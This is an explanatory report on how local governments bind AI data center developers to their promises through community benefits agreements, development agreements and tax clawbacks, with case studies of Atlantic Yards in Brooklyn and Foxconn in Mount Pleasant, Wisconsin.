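# Binding AI data center developers to local commitments: community benefits agreements, development agreements and tax clawbacks

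## How a promise to a host community becomes a legal obligation

An AI data center is a building or campus of buildings that houses the computers companies use to train and run AI models. It needs land, a lot of electricity, sometimes a lot of water, and permission from a local government. Its developers often want a tax break too. To get these things, they promise the host community (the town, city or county where they build, including its residents) benefits such as permanent jobs, money for schools and parks, clean power, and limits on noise. These promises usually aren't legally binding without a contract. American towns, counties and states can write them into contracts, chiefly community benefits agreements, development agreements, and tax incentives that a company loses or repays if it misses a target.

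In 1988 General Motors asked Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, to halve the personal property tax on a $75 million project at its Willow Run plant for twelve years. The plant manager told a public hearing that, given "favorable market demand," the project would let Willow Run "maintain continuous employment." The township board approved the tax break unanimously. Three years later GM announced that it would move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered the company to keep the work at Willow Run under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a clear promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract.

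In *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order. It held that companies naturally talk about jobs when they ask for tax relief, and that such talk is not evidence of a promise. The court also thought that nobody could reasonably have relied on the manager's words. A county commissioner had complained at the same hearing that the company was committing to nothing, and the board had then approved the tax break without any condition about keeping the plant open.

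*The Ideal Deal* (Weber and Santacroce, 2007), a contract handbook for local governments, discusses that case alongside two others. Duluth, Minnesota, issued $10 million in bonds to help a company buy and modernize a tool plant. The parties discussed a jobs guarantee but left it out of the final agreement, so the city lost in court when the company began moving equipment away. In Roanoke, Virginia, a bank agreed to create 200 jobs, to maintain those and 359 existing jobs for five years, and to pay $400 for each missing job. When the bank closed the operation, it paid what it owed. But the rate was so low that even the loss of all 559 jobs would have required a payment of only $223,600, less than the $326,000 the bank had already drawn from the city's grant.

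### Who signs, and who does not

The company the public associates with a data center may have no contract with the host community. In a simple case, a landowner sells or leases a site to a developer, who obtains the approvals and builds the data center. The developer sets up a project company to own only this project, and that company may have few assets of its own. The project company leases the building to a tenant, often a cloud company, which sells computing power to an AI company. The local government contracts with whoever applies for the approval or tax break, usually someone near the start of this chain.

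Lancium owns the land at the large campus in Abilene, Texas, and leased part of it to Crusoe, which builds the data centers for Oracle, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's entry for a state award, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centers. The city and county agreed their first tax abatements for the site with Lancium in 2021, and amended them in 2025 so that development partners such as Crusoe could take part. OpenAI is three commercial relationships removed from Lancium, the company with which the city first dealt.

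Project companies sign some of these contracts. Haskell County, Texas, signed a tax abatement agreement in June 2026 with Haskell DC Owner, LLC, a Delaware company that the agreement defines as the "Project Entity." Sometimes the host community does not know which company is behind the project. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states for *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) and found that in most of them officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what looked like shell companies. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city's development corporation signed a secrecy agreement with an unknown firm called Balloonist LLC, and the company behind the project was Meta, according to PBS Wisconsin's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals*. In some places, developers apply for permits before they have found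 a tenant, so there is no AI company to sign.

A contract ordinarily binds only its parties. A developer that has promised clean power can pass the duty on to its tenant through the lease, but the host community then depends on a lease it did not negotiate and may never see.

### What each side gives

Local governments impose duties on data centers mainly through ordinances and contracts. An ordinance is a local law that applies to every project that fits its definition, including future projects, and the public can comment before it passes. A contract covers one project, and the parties can negotiate it with less public comment, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* notes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, much prefers legislation for that reason. Local officials who have used both describe them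 as complements, because a zoning code cannot capture one developer's particular commitments and a contract cannot repair a gap in the code. An ordinance is not always stronger than a contract. In Benton County, Arkansas, the penalty for breaking the data center ordinance is $1,000, according to the AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*.

A permit condition applies public law to a single site. Where zoning allows data centers "by right," a project that meets the general criteria is approved automatically, and the government has no chance to ask for more. Where zoning requires a conditional use permit, the developer accepts conditions in exchange for permission, and the government can revoke the permit if the developer breaks them. St. Louis used both a permit and a contract for one data center. The permit requires closed-loop cooling and a yearly noise report from an outside expert, and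 the contract provides for a payment of $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in all.

In a community benefits agreement (CBA), the developer promises specified local benefits in exchange for the other side's approval, support or agreement not to oppose the project. The other side may be a local government or a private coalition of residents' groups, unions and environmental organizations. A coalition cannot grant permits, but it can offer to testify in favor of the project or drop a lawsuit. In 2001, a Los Angeles coalition reached such an agreement with the developer of a sports and entertainment district, securing $1 million for parks and a commitment that 70% of the jobs would pay the city's living wage. Private agreements remain rare for data centers. Some states restrict local governments' use of CBAs. Texas prevents them from requiring CBAs, according to *Powering Progress*, a guide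 to these agreements from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization. In Tennessee, local governments may not make a CBA a condition of state incentives or tax breaks. The US Constitution also limits what a government may demand in exchange for an approval.

In a development agreement, the government fixes the rules that will apply to a project for some years, and the developer makes commitments in return. A 2026 agreement for a data center in central Texas allows the developer, CloudBurst, to proceed under current county rules even if the county later changes them (The Real Deal, *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center*, 2026). In DeKalb, Illinois, later ordinances apply to the project only if the developers accept them. Exemption from later rules is a considerable concession when many towns are still writing their first data center rules.

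The labels overlap in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten data center agreements and treats all of them as CBAs, though only the one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has that title. The others have titles such as "development agreement" or "memorandum of agreement."

Governments use tax instruments to trade public revenue for private investment. A tax abatement reduces or cancels tax on a project for a set period. In Texas, for example, a local government can exempt all or part of the increase in a property's value for up to ten years. A payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) replaces some or all of the tax the project would otherwise owe. Marysville, Ohio, combines the two. It exempts each new building on its data center site from real property tax for 15 years, and the developer makes a yearly payment with an estimated base of $1.2 million.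 Such a payment returns part of the tax given up, though it can look like a gift. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if an abatement saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, the developer must pay the community at least $900 for it to break even.

Two other terms determine what happens when the company underdelivers. A clawback requires the company to repay a benefit it has already received. A performance-based incentive avoids the need for repayment because the government pays only after the company meets the target. Under the City of Corpus Christi's *Net Zero Carbon One LLC Chapter 380 Executed Agreement*, for example, the city owes the company nothing until the project is built, running and producing tax revenue.

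### The clauses that decide whether a promise holds

To enforce a promise, a court needs a way to measure whether the developer kept it. Marysville's agreement mentions about 50 full-time jobs and a $4 million payroll by the end of 2036, but states that these are good-faith estimates, so a smaller payroll would not breach the agreement. Wording that requires only effort has the same effect. Under the St. Louis terms, the developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its energy from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it "must endeavor" to buy renewable energy credits, which Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) criticizes as no real penalty. Even a firm number needs a deadline and a definition. Contracts in Iowa have defined a full-time job as eight hours a day, five days a week, fifty weeks a year. In 2002, after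 a Kansas business claimed a tax exemption for hiring, the state's Court of Appeals ruled that an employer who hires five people and dismisses ten has not added five employees.

Someone must then check whether the company has kept its commitments. An investigation of Ohio's enterprise zones, which Weber and Santacroce cite, found that no major city there routinely visited the companies it subsidized. A reporting requirement shifts this work to the company. Intel's 1994 agreement with Washington County and Hillsboro, Oregon, went further and made Intel responsible for documenting its compliance. A company's own figures still need to be checked, for example against state unemployment insurance records, which list employees and their wages each quarter. In 2012 the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First surveyed 238 state subsidy programs and found that 215 required companies to report results. In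 67 of those, no agency independently verified the figures, according to the group's *Key Reforms*.

The parties to an agreement can sue to enforce it, but residents who are not parties often cannot unless a statute gives them the right. A promise made to a city therefore depends on the city's willingness to enforce it years later, perhaps under a different mayor. A private CBA makes the community coalition a party, so the coalition can sue, but it then has to pay for a lawsuit against a much richer developer. Weber and Santacroce recommend a clause awarding legal fees and another stating that a delay in enforcement does not waive the right to enforce.

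Most contracts give the company a cure period, which is time to fix a breach before any remedy begins. It is 15 days in DeKalb, with extensions possible, and 90 days in Marysville. The period can be much longer for job targets. Weber and Santacroce describe a two-year grace period in Minnesota and a year's probation in Indianapolis. Exceptions can do more damage than delay, as in some Ohio agreements that excused missing jobs if a state official attributed the shortfall to "market conditions."

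If the developer breaches the agreement, the host community might ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. Judges are reluctant to grant one, especially if it would force a business to keep operating, and Pima County, Arizona, gave up the right to seek one in its data center agreement. Ordinary damages require proof of loss, and it is hard to prove how much a town loses when 40 promised jobs are missing. Liquidated damages avoid that problem because the parties fix the sum in advance. Under the St. Louis terms, from 2029 the developer owes $15,000 in liquidated damages for every $100,000 by which local tax revenue falls short of the projection. This is easy to calculate, but the city still bears 85% of any shortfall.

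The sum must still roughly match the likely harm. In Weber and Santacroce's example, a court would treat damages of $60 million on a $30 million incentive as a penalty and refuse to enforce them unless a statute allowed them.

A community can't collect from a company that has no assets, so the contract needs security for payment. The World Resources Institute warns that a community that signs with a project company alone may hold a worthless contract if that company dissolves or goes bankrupt, and it recommends requiring the parent company to sign too. The parent can also give a guaranty, which is a promise to pay if the project company does not. A letter of credit commits a bank to pay on demand, while in an escrow arrangement a third party holds the money from the start. In Marysville, if the data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to 100% of the taxes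 for that year and the two before it, and a lien on the property secures that claim.

Finally, unless the contract provides otherwise, the original developer may sell the data center without passing its promises on to the buyer. A well-drafted agreement requires any buyer to take on the duties in writing and bars a transfer without the host community's consent. Many of the ten agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared allow transfers without that consent, at least to some buyers. Marysville's developer, for example, can assign its agreement without consent to affiliates, successors in a merger or a purchaser of its assets, and is released from liability once it gives notice.

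### One broken promise under different contracts

Suppose a firm promises 100 jobs, receives $10 million from a county, and creates only 60 jobs, missing its target by 40%. The table shows how much of the money it keeps under different terms, including an older sliding scale from Iowa that Weber and Santacroce reproduce. Under that scale, a firm that created between half and three quarters of its promised jobs repaid half the percentage it had missed, so this firm would repay 20% of the $10 million.

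| Term in the contract | County recovers | Firm ends up with | Public cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clawback | $0 | $10 million | about $167,000 |
| Iowa's sliding scale | $2 million | $8 million | about $133,000 |
| Proportional clawback | $4 million | $6 million | $100,000 |
| Full clawback | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 paid after each job exists | nothing to recover | $6 million | $100,000 |
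| $10 million paid only once 100 jobs exist | nothing to recover | $0 | $0 |

A proportional clawback restores the price the county originally agreed to, $100,000 a job. A full clawback leaves the county with 60 jobs for free, and companies object to that, especially when they fail near the end of the term after years of performing. Weber and Santacroce expected courts to resist remedies that give one side a windfall. Yet the Michigan Court of Appeals has upheld a 100% clawback written as liquidated damages. The law firm Kutak Rock criticizes that case as unfair in *Owens-Brockway, VWS and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks*.

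Suppose the firm that signed is a project company with $1 million left and no guarantor. It owes the county $4 million under the proportional clawback or $10 million under the full one, but the county can collect at most $1 million either way. Each job then costs the county at least $150,000. The county avoids this risk if it pays only after the firm performs, because it still has its money if the firm falls short.

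Companies prefer upfront payment to payment after performance because they want cash while they are building. A tax abatement falls between the two. The company receives the benefit year by year, so the county can cancel future years even if it cannot recover past ones. A county that pays after performance still needs a clawback, because a firm can hire 100 people, collect the money and then dismiss them.

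## Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn: housing promised with monthly damages

Most accounts treat the 2001 agreement over the Los Angeles sports and entertainment district as the first full CBA. The district, now called L.A. Live, is beside the Staples Center arena, and a coalition from the surrounding Figueroa Corridor signed the agreement. Besides the park money and the living-wage goal, the *Community Benefits Program* attached to the contract provided for permanent affordable housing, basic services and job opportunities aimed at nearby residents.

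In *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, Marantz (2015) found that the parties to the L.A. Live community benefits agreement (CBA) technically complied with many of its terms, but that some of those terms achieved little. Other results that people credited to the CBA came partly from separate public policies. Marantz also warns that the more complex a CBA is, the harder it is to assess what happened and who was responsible. The L.A. Live agreement covered the largest development in contemporary downtown Los Angeles, according to Saito and Truong (2014) in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement*.

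### The 2005 agreement and its missing monitor

New York City's first CBA was for Atlantic Yards, a plan for an arena and 15 or 16 towers in Brooklyn. The developer Forest City Ratner announced it in 2003 as a $2.5 billion project, according to *ESD pitches $5B plan to complete Pacific Park* (Miller, 2026). Part of the site is a working rail yard, and six of the towers need an expensive platform over the tracks. Empire State Development, the state agency in charge, took over the sites through eminent domain (the power to take private property for a public purpose) and leased them to developers. The approved plan included 6,430 apartments, of which 2,250 were to be "affordable," meaning reserved for households under certain income limits.

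Forest City signed the CBA with eight local groups in June 2005, and Mayor Michael Bloomberg signed as a witness. The promises covered housing, job training, small businesses, community facilities and more, according to Our Time Press' *What Ever Happened to the Atlantic Yards Community Benefits Agreement*.

Critics doubted that the groups were independent, because the developer helped fund them. Forest City's executive vice president, Jim Stuckey, said in 2005 that the company was committed to the CBA's targets and "that means we will have to partially fund many of these programs," as quoted in WNYC's *As Barclays Opens, Neighbors Still Grumble*. A small nonprofit does need money to run a training program, but a group that depends on a developer's money also has a reason not to sue that developer. Julian Gross, an expert on CBAs, considered such financial ties usually a conflict of interest,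 according to Oder (2012), in *Where's the Independent Compliance Monitor for the CBA?*. Norman Oder, a journalist, has covered the project on a watchdog blog for two decades, and much of the public record about it comes from that reporting.

To address such doubts, the CBA provided for an independent compliance monitor. A committee set up under the agreement had to advertise the post and hire someone "as soon as reasonably practicable," and the developer would pay up to $100,000 a year. The monitor would oversee the duties of both the developer and the groups and investigate complaints, according to the text Oder (2006) quotes. Almost every section of the CBA refers to the monitor, whom the Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *Still No Compliance Monitor At Brooklyn’s Atlantic Yards* (2012) describes as the contract's primary means of enforcement. In 2006 Bertha Lewis of ACORN, one of the eight groups,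 cited the monitor in defending the agreement's credibility.

Nobody ever filled the post, although a request for proposals went out in 2007. In 2010 a Forest City executive argued that the CBA had taken effect only when work on the arena began that March, the New York news site City Limits reported. The contract also made the committee responsible for hiring and the developer responsible for paying, so each could wait for the other.

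The groups that signed the CBA could still have tried to enforce it, but they never had the political will or the budget, according to Oder (2023). The agreement also had no successor clause specifying who would take over Forest City's duties if it sold the project. Forest City left in 2018. By 2022, City Limits pointed out, it was unclear which company the CBA would be enforced against.

Oder (2016) credits the one group that was still active with distributing free arena tickets and with a community foundation that started about ten years after the agreement was signed. Another group, BUILD, failed in its job-training efforts, and many other initiatives never started. The affordable housing also changed, because the state's contracts defined "affordable" very loosely and later changes in tax breaks and subsidies made it attractive to build units for households earning 130% of the area's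 median income.

Gross thought the weakness was regional and said that New York CBAs "are not written for accountability." Brooklyn looks bad compared with Los Angeles, but it is hard to say how bad, because Marantz studied the same Los Angeles agreement as Saito and Truong. One relatively successful CBA can't show how often developers comply with others.

### The 2014 settlement

The monthly damages clause comes from a separate deal that different groups made nine years later. Under a 2009 agreement with the state, the developer had until 2035 to finish the affordable housing. A coalition called BrooklynSpeaks prepared a lawsuit arguing that this delay violated federal fair housing law because it fell hardest on Black residents of the surrounding districts, whom rising rents were pushing out. On June 27, 2014, the coalition dropped its claims in return for commitments from the state, the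 city and Forest City. BrooklynSpeaks lists these commitments in its summary of the deal.

The state agency promised to require all 2,250 affordable apartments by 2025, ten years early. It also set up an oversight body with a fourteen-member board. Local elected officials would appoint five of the members. The developer gave $250,000 for tenant protection. In the same year, Greenland USA, a subsidiary of a Shanghai company, took a majority share of the project and renamed it Pacific Park.

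Each affordable apartment had to have at least a temporary certificate of occupancy, the city's permission to move people in, by May 2025. The developer would owe $2,000 a month for each apartment that missed the deadline. The payments would go to a city housing trust fund, and the city said it would spend them on affordable housing in the four nearby community districts.

This clause was much better than anything in the 2005 CBA because it set a numerical target, a fixed deadline, and damages anyone could calculate. But the state agency wrote the damages into its own contract with the developer, so the agency would collect them. BrooklynSpeaks had a letter from the agency promising to impose them.

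The deadline was also "subject to extensions" in the project's other documents. Oder (2018), in *Unavoidable Delay*, read those documents seven years before the deadline and found the grounds for an extension open to dispute. The development agreement extended deadlines for "Unavoidable Delay." An appendix excluded a developer's inability to obtain financing from that term, but the section on this phase of the project seemed to count a lack of financing or housing subsidies. The definition also covered "governmental action or restriction," which a developer that needs approvals from several public agencies can nearly always cite as a cause of delay.

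The developer missed an early deadline, May 12, 2022, to build a large glass-enclosed public hall, the "Urban Room," in front of the arena. The damages for missing that date would build up to $10 million over twelve months, according to a letter that BrooklynSpeaks published. When reporters asked whether it would collect, the state agency did not answer directly and instead cited the popularity of the open plaza there, City Limits reported. Many Brooklyn residents probably did prefer the plaza, which had become a gathering place for protests in 2020. Gib Veconi, who had helped negotiate the 2014 settlement, objected that the state was again putting a developer's interests ahead of a public commitment.

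### What the state collected

According to Gothamist's *Why did NY waive $5.25M in Atlantic Yards fines?*, developers had completed 1,374 affordable apartments by the deadline. That left 876 missing, though some documents count 877. At $2,000 per missing apartment, the damages came to $1,752,000 a month, or just over $21 million a year.

Greenland could not easily pay the damages. In 2022 it had defaulted on nearly $350 million of loans tied to the rail yard sites, and the lenders were moving to foreclose. Early in 2025 the agency's chief executive, Hope Knight, still told a legislative hearing that unless a new developer came forward with a plan, "we obviously would have to move forward with pursuing liquidated damages." The agency then said it would suspend the damages if it could agree on "very clear milestones" with a new developer, according to Gothamist's *NY lets Brooklyn's Atlantic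 Yards owner skirt huge penalties*.

In August 2025 state officials acknowledged that they had left more than $5.2 million in damages, about three months' worth, uncollected, according to Oder (2025). They were not keeping a running total of what Greenland owed. The agency had tied the damages to new deadlines, and the developers quickly missed the first of those too.

That October a joint venture led by Cirrus Real Estate Partners and LCOR took over the remaining sites. Greenland kept a stake but no active role. The state agreed to accept $12 million in installments in place of the damages, with $4.5 million upfront, according to The Real Deal's *Pacific Park gets new development team, $12M for affordable housing fund* (2025). If the parties had not signed a memorandum outlining the project by July 31, 2026, the state could still claim the full damages back to June 1, 2025, minus any installments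 already paid.

They signed a non-binding one in July 2026, and the agency at first refused to release it. Cirrus's payments should have reached $7 million by the end of that month and should reach $12 million by the end of 2027, according to Oder's *How Much Money Does Cirrus Workforce Housing Have*.

BrooklynSpeaks estimates in *In the new Atlantic Yards plan, the public pays more* that damages for the whole expected delay would total nearly $180 million, because some of the apartments may not be ready until after 2040. The table compares the renegotiated payment with the amount that would have been due under the 2014 formula.

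| Basis | Amount |
|---|---|
| One month's damages on 876 apartments | $1.75 million |
| One year's damages | $21.0 million |
| June 2025 to November 2026 (18 months) | $31.5 million |
| Whole expected delay, as estimated by BrooklynSpeaks | about $180 million |
| Payment agreed in October 2025 | $12 million |

The $12 million equals less than seven months of damages. The state, by contrast, has committed $350 million toward the first part of the rail yard platform, as Oder reported when the memorandum came out in August 2026. The new developers want to build 8,812 apartments in total, 2,382 more than the approved plan allows, but only 366 of the additional apartments would be affordable. The governor supports the plan, and the state was starting its approval process in September 2026, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026).

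### The state's reasons and the replies

The agency's main reason for leniency was fear of a lawsuit. Since 2022 Greenland had blamed the delays on the expiry of a state tax break, a lack of housing subsidies, slow dealings with the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which controls the rail yard, and the agency's own reluctance to approve a larger building on another part of the site. The agency rejected those claims in 2023, saying Greenland had not backed them up within the 20 days the contract allowed. But in August 2025 an agency lawyer told the oversight board that the claims still presented "legal complications and risks." Another official said a suit over the damages would stall the project.

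Oder (2025), in *Does developer Greenland USA have a case for Unavoidable Delay?*, doubts that the danger was so great. New York courts tend to side with state agencies, and foreclosure had already stalled the project for years without litigation. The agency also had leverage, because Greenland wanted to shift the bulk of an unbuilt tower from beside the arena to a site across the street and needed state approval to do so. Veconi, by then a member of the oversight board, asked how the agency could dispute Greenland's excuses and also rely on them to justify an extension.

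Oder reports in *Workshop Yields a Few Clues on Project’s Future* that the agency later added that full enforcement would raise the project's cost. Veconi had already called leniency a "bailout" and argued that the incoming investors were sophisticated and had bought distressed debt knowing that the damages came with it. If so, the liability should have lowered the price they paid, and forgiving it afterwards gave them a windfall.

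That argument is persuasive for a modest liability, but less so for the full $180 million in damages. Oder estimates that Cirrus paid between $50 million and $100 million for its share of Greenland's debt, so a buyer who expected to pay the full damages as well might have walked away. Still, the range between $12 million and $180 million is wide, and the agency did not publicly explain at the time how it had arrived at the lower figure.

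Ten local elected officials compared the damages with the developers' payments to the MTA for the right to build over the tracks. The MTA had kept collecting those payments, and the new team agreed to pay it $11 million a year, so collecting from these companies was possible. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developers need those rights to build, while paying damages would get them nothing new.

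The agency could also have let the damages accumulate and decided later how much to demand. In August 2025 the oversight board passed a motion asking the agency to calculate the accruing damages, but the board can only advise. Two months later the state settled for $12 million.

### Why the holder of a damages clause may not use it

Developers are most likely to miss a housing deadline when they have run out of money, so large damages tend to fall due when they are hardest to pay. Empire State Development wanted the towers built, whereas a creditor that only wanted money would have pressed its claim and taken what it could get. The agency had already spent two decades on the project. It would have to fight any lawsuit over the damages, and the proceeds would go to a city fund, so enforcement would bring it more trouble than benefit. New York State has had to make a similar choice about Tesla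 in Buffalo, where the penalty for missing the jobs target was $41.2 million.

The people who wanted the damages collected had little control over them. BrooklynSpeaks had already given up its fair housing claims in 2014 as its side of the bargain. Michelle de la Uz, another of the coalition's negotiators, said that the agency "can't unilaterally make that decision" to lift the damages. But the development agreement gives the agency a "Right To Refrain" from exercising any of its rights, and the coalition would have had to go to court to establish that its own letter overrode that provision. Robert Puca, who lives opposite the rail yard, told the agency at the August 2025 meeting that the agency worried about being sued by Greenland but not by BrooklynSpeaks.

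The outcome could have been different if the settlement had let the coalition or the housing fund claim the damages directly, without relying on a reluctant agency. A letter of credit payable to the fund would also have helped with Greenland's weak finances, and Greenland would have had to sue to recover the money, rather than the state having to sue to collect it. Greenland had agreed to post a $180 million letter of credit with the MTA for the platform, so the requirement would not have been unusual.

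A higher monthly rate might have made matters worse by giving the agency even more reason to fear for the project. The existing rate was already low compared with the cost of replacing the housing. BrooklynSpeaks estimates that the $168 million gap between its figure and the $12 million could help fund about 850 apartments elsewhere, or roughly $200,000 per apartment. At $2,000 a month, damages for one missing apartment would take more than eight years to reach that amount.

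BrooklynSpeaks has called for an independent body to oversee the new plan, and the agency has pushed back.

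## Foxconn in Wisconsin: lost state credits and an enforced local guaranty

In 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for making iPhones, announced at the White House that it would spend $10 billion on a liquid-crystal screen factory in Wisconsin and hire 13,000 people. It chose farmland in Mount Pleasant, a village of about 27,000 in Racine County. Foxconn never built that factory, and by the end of 2024 it had created 1,242 jobs, less than a tenth of the number it had promised.

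Two contracts covered most of the public money. The state offered tax credits that Foxconn could claim only after hiring and investing, and the company lost nearly all of them because it fell short. The village and county borrowed money and bought land before Foxconn had built anything, and in return Foxconn guaranteed that it would pay property tax on at least a minimum value. The village and county collected the payments their contract required, unlike the New York agency at Atlantic Yards. Microsoft has since bought much of the land once meant for Foxconn and is building AI data centers on it.

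### The state's credits

The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC) signed the state's contract with Foxconn in November 2017, offering up to $2.85 billion over 15 years. Foxconn could claim 15% of its capital investment and needed to invest $9 billion to earn the full $1.35 billion (WEDC, 2017). The remaining $1.5 billion was for jobs. If Foxconn missed a year's job threshold by 40%, it would also lose 40% of its investment credits, so a highly automated plant with few workers would have earned much less.

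In 2020 WEDC refused to award credits because Foxconn was not building the factory described in the contract. According to McGregor (2022), in *‘We’re stuck with this white elephant’*, the company had put up several smaller buildings and had talked at various times of making electric vehicles, ventilators and coffee robots. WEDC could refuse on that ground because the contract named a product. If the contract had counted only jobs and dollars invested, the state would have had to pay for whatever Foxconn built.

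The parties replaced the contract in April 2021. The new contract's definition of the project covers almost anything that helps to run "a technology and manufacturing ecosystem" (Cushman 2021). It offered $80 million in tax credits over six years. The state could recover all the credits if Foxconn defaulted, whereas the old contract had allowed varying levels of recovery, according to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*.

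| State contract | Maximum credits | Jobs | Investment | Credits per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 original | $2.85 billion | 13,000 | $10 billion | about $219,000 |
| 2021 amendment | $80 million | 1,454 | $672 million | about $55,000 |
| 2025 amendment | $96 million | 2,616 | $1.2 billion | about $37,000 |
| Achieved by end of 2024 | $62.9 million | 1,242 | $717 million | about $51,000 |

Governor Tony Evers said the 2021 amendment would save taxpayers $2.77 billion, the difference between the maximum credits under the old and new contracts. The state would have owed the larger sum only if Foxconn had kept its original promises. Foxconn was earning nothing under the old contract, so the amendment let it earn credits it could not otherwise have received. In exchange, the state got a stronger clawback and no longer risked paying $219,000 a job if Foxconn revived its first plan.

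The new contract also applied from January 2020, more than a year before the parties signed it. WEDC awarded Foxconn $28.8 million in credits for 2020 alone, nearly half of all the credits the company had earned by the end of 2024. The credits for 2020 can't have persuaded Foxconn to hire or build, because it had already done so.

To earn any state credits for 2020, Foxconn needed 481 eligible employees at the end of the year, and WEDC counted 579. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation* (2022) found that WEDC had followed its written procedures when verifying the company's information. But the headcount doesn't show whether the employees had work to do. McGregor cites a 2020 report by the news site The Verge that Foxconn employed hundreds of people in Wisconsin, some of whom did not know what their jobs were. The implication was that Foxconn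 had hired them to qualify for state money.

Foxconn's later employment looks more like that of an ordinary factory. It had 768 eligible jobs at the end of 2021 (Fortune, 2023) and 1,029 a year later (WPR, *Foxconn qualifies for third round of state subsidies for scaled-down development*, 2023). By then it was making data servers and microinverters, which convert power from solar panels.

In November 2025, five weeks before Foxconn's deadline to reach 1,454 jobs, WEDC's board approved a second amendment. At the last verified count, Foxconn was 212 jobs short of that target, though it had already passed the investment target. WEDC (2025) describes the amendment as support for an expansion. It adds up to $16 million in credits and requires 2,616 jobs by the end of 2029, about a fifth of the original 13,000. Foxconn makes AI servers in the county, and in September 2026 it said it had more than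 1,000 employees there and planned to add about 700 by mid-2027, according to *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026).

### The local guaranty

Mount Pleasant paid for the site through a tax incremental district. When a local government creates such a district, it records the value of the property in it. For some years afterward, taxes on any increase in that value go toward the project's public costs instead of the usual budgets of the village, county and schools. If the project fails, those taxes may not be enough to repay the debt.

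The village and county planned $764 million of public investment and later raised that to $911 million, WPR reported. The village's annual budget was $23 million. Lawrence Tabak, who wrote a book about the project, compared this to someone with a $50,000 income buying a $10 million house. The two governments ended up owing less than planned. Their outstanding principal peaked at $350 million at the end of 2018 and was $246 million at the end of 2024, according to the Village of Mount Pleasant's *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025).

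Racine County's *Resolution No. 2017-82* (2017) contains the terms of the local contract, a development agreement from December 2017. Foxconn promised the village and county the same $10 billion factory and 13,000 jobs it had promised the state. The agreement set no payment for failing to deliver either one, which left the local governments with whatever remedies a court might grant. The jobs clause also referred to the state contract, so after the state cut its target to 1,454 jobs, it was unclear how many the village could still demand.

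The clause on property value was much more exact. From January 1, 2023, until the end of 2047, the added value of Foxconn's main site, called Area I, had to be at least $1.4 billion. In any year when it was lower, Foxconn would owe its ordinary property tax plus a make-up payment:

*make-up payment = tax on $1.4 billion of added value − tax on the actual added value*

Both parts use that year's tax rate. For 2026 the village expected a rate of about $15.62 per $1,000, so tax on $1.4 billion would be about $21.87 million. The actual added value of Area I was about $410 million, on which Foxconn would owe $6.41 million in ordinary tax. The difference, $15.46 million, is the make-up payment.

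This formula protects the village if the property loses value. The added value of Area I fell by about $179 million in the January 2025 valuation, which reduced the ordinary tax and raised the make-up payment. But a lower tax rate reduces the guaranteed tax. At the 2020 rate of $20.64, Foxconn's guaranteed tax would have been about $28.9 million a year, $7 million more than at the 2026 rate.

Three Wisconsin corporations in the Foxconn group signed the agreement, each liable for all the obligations under it. The guarantor was another affiliate, registered in the Cayman Islands. Residents had reason to worry about collecting from such companies, but the local governments also held security. Foxconn deposited $60 million in cash to buy land around the main site, and the village and county would hold a first mortgage on any of that land Foxconn acquired. The affiliate's guaranty began at $135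 million, according to Racine County, bringing the total with the cash to $195 million. The village could also suspend payments it owed Foxconn if Foxconn stopped making its own.

In 2022 experts disagreed about whether Foxconn would pay. McGregor's article put the coming bill at $36 million or more a year, including charges for land. Victor Shih, a professor of Chinese finance and politics, thought this was "not a lot for a company like Foxconn," which had revenues of $181 billion. Tabak doubted that Foxconn, which had complained about $200 hotel rooms, would pay the bill "for nothing."

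Foxconn paid the village $14.3 million in 2024 for tax year 2023 and another $15 million for tax year 2024, according to *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026). The village projected in its report that the $15.46 million payment for 2026 would be the last.

Collection was easier here than at Atlantic Yards because Foxconn, unlike Greenland, was solvent, and because the village controlled the money for the first payment before it was due. When Microsoft bought land in late 2023, the village kept $16 million of the price that it would otherwise have owed Foxconn and used it for the 2023 make-up payment and part of a charge for land, according to RCEDC's *Microsoft Datacenter Footprint Expansion* (2023), a fact sheet from the county's economic development corporation.

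The village and county also couldn't simply forgive the payments. To sell their bonds, they had promised bondholders and the state not to amend certain parts of the Foxconn agreement until they had repaid the debt or set aside enough to do so. Those parts included the value guaranty, which lenders were relying on for repayment. Racine County's *Implementation Agreement to Enable a Third-Party Project in Area III* records the promise.

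### How much the guaranty costs Foxconn

A make-up payment works more like an interest-free loan to the district than a penalty. Once the village and county have repaid their main debts, Foxconn gets a share of the leftover tax revenue until it has recovered its make-up payments. Part of that revenue comes from taxes on Microsoft's first data center site. The village's 2025 projections show Foxconn recovering nearly everything it has paid beyond ordinary property tax, including the special assessments, which are yearly charges that repay the county for buying the land.

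| Foxconn's payment | Total | When Foxconn gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cash advance for land, 2017 | $60.0 million | 2023 |
| Special assessments, 2020–2033 | $91.9 million | 2023 and 2033–2036 |
| Make-up payments, 2024–2026 | $44.8 million | 2036–2038 |

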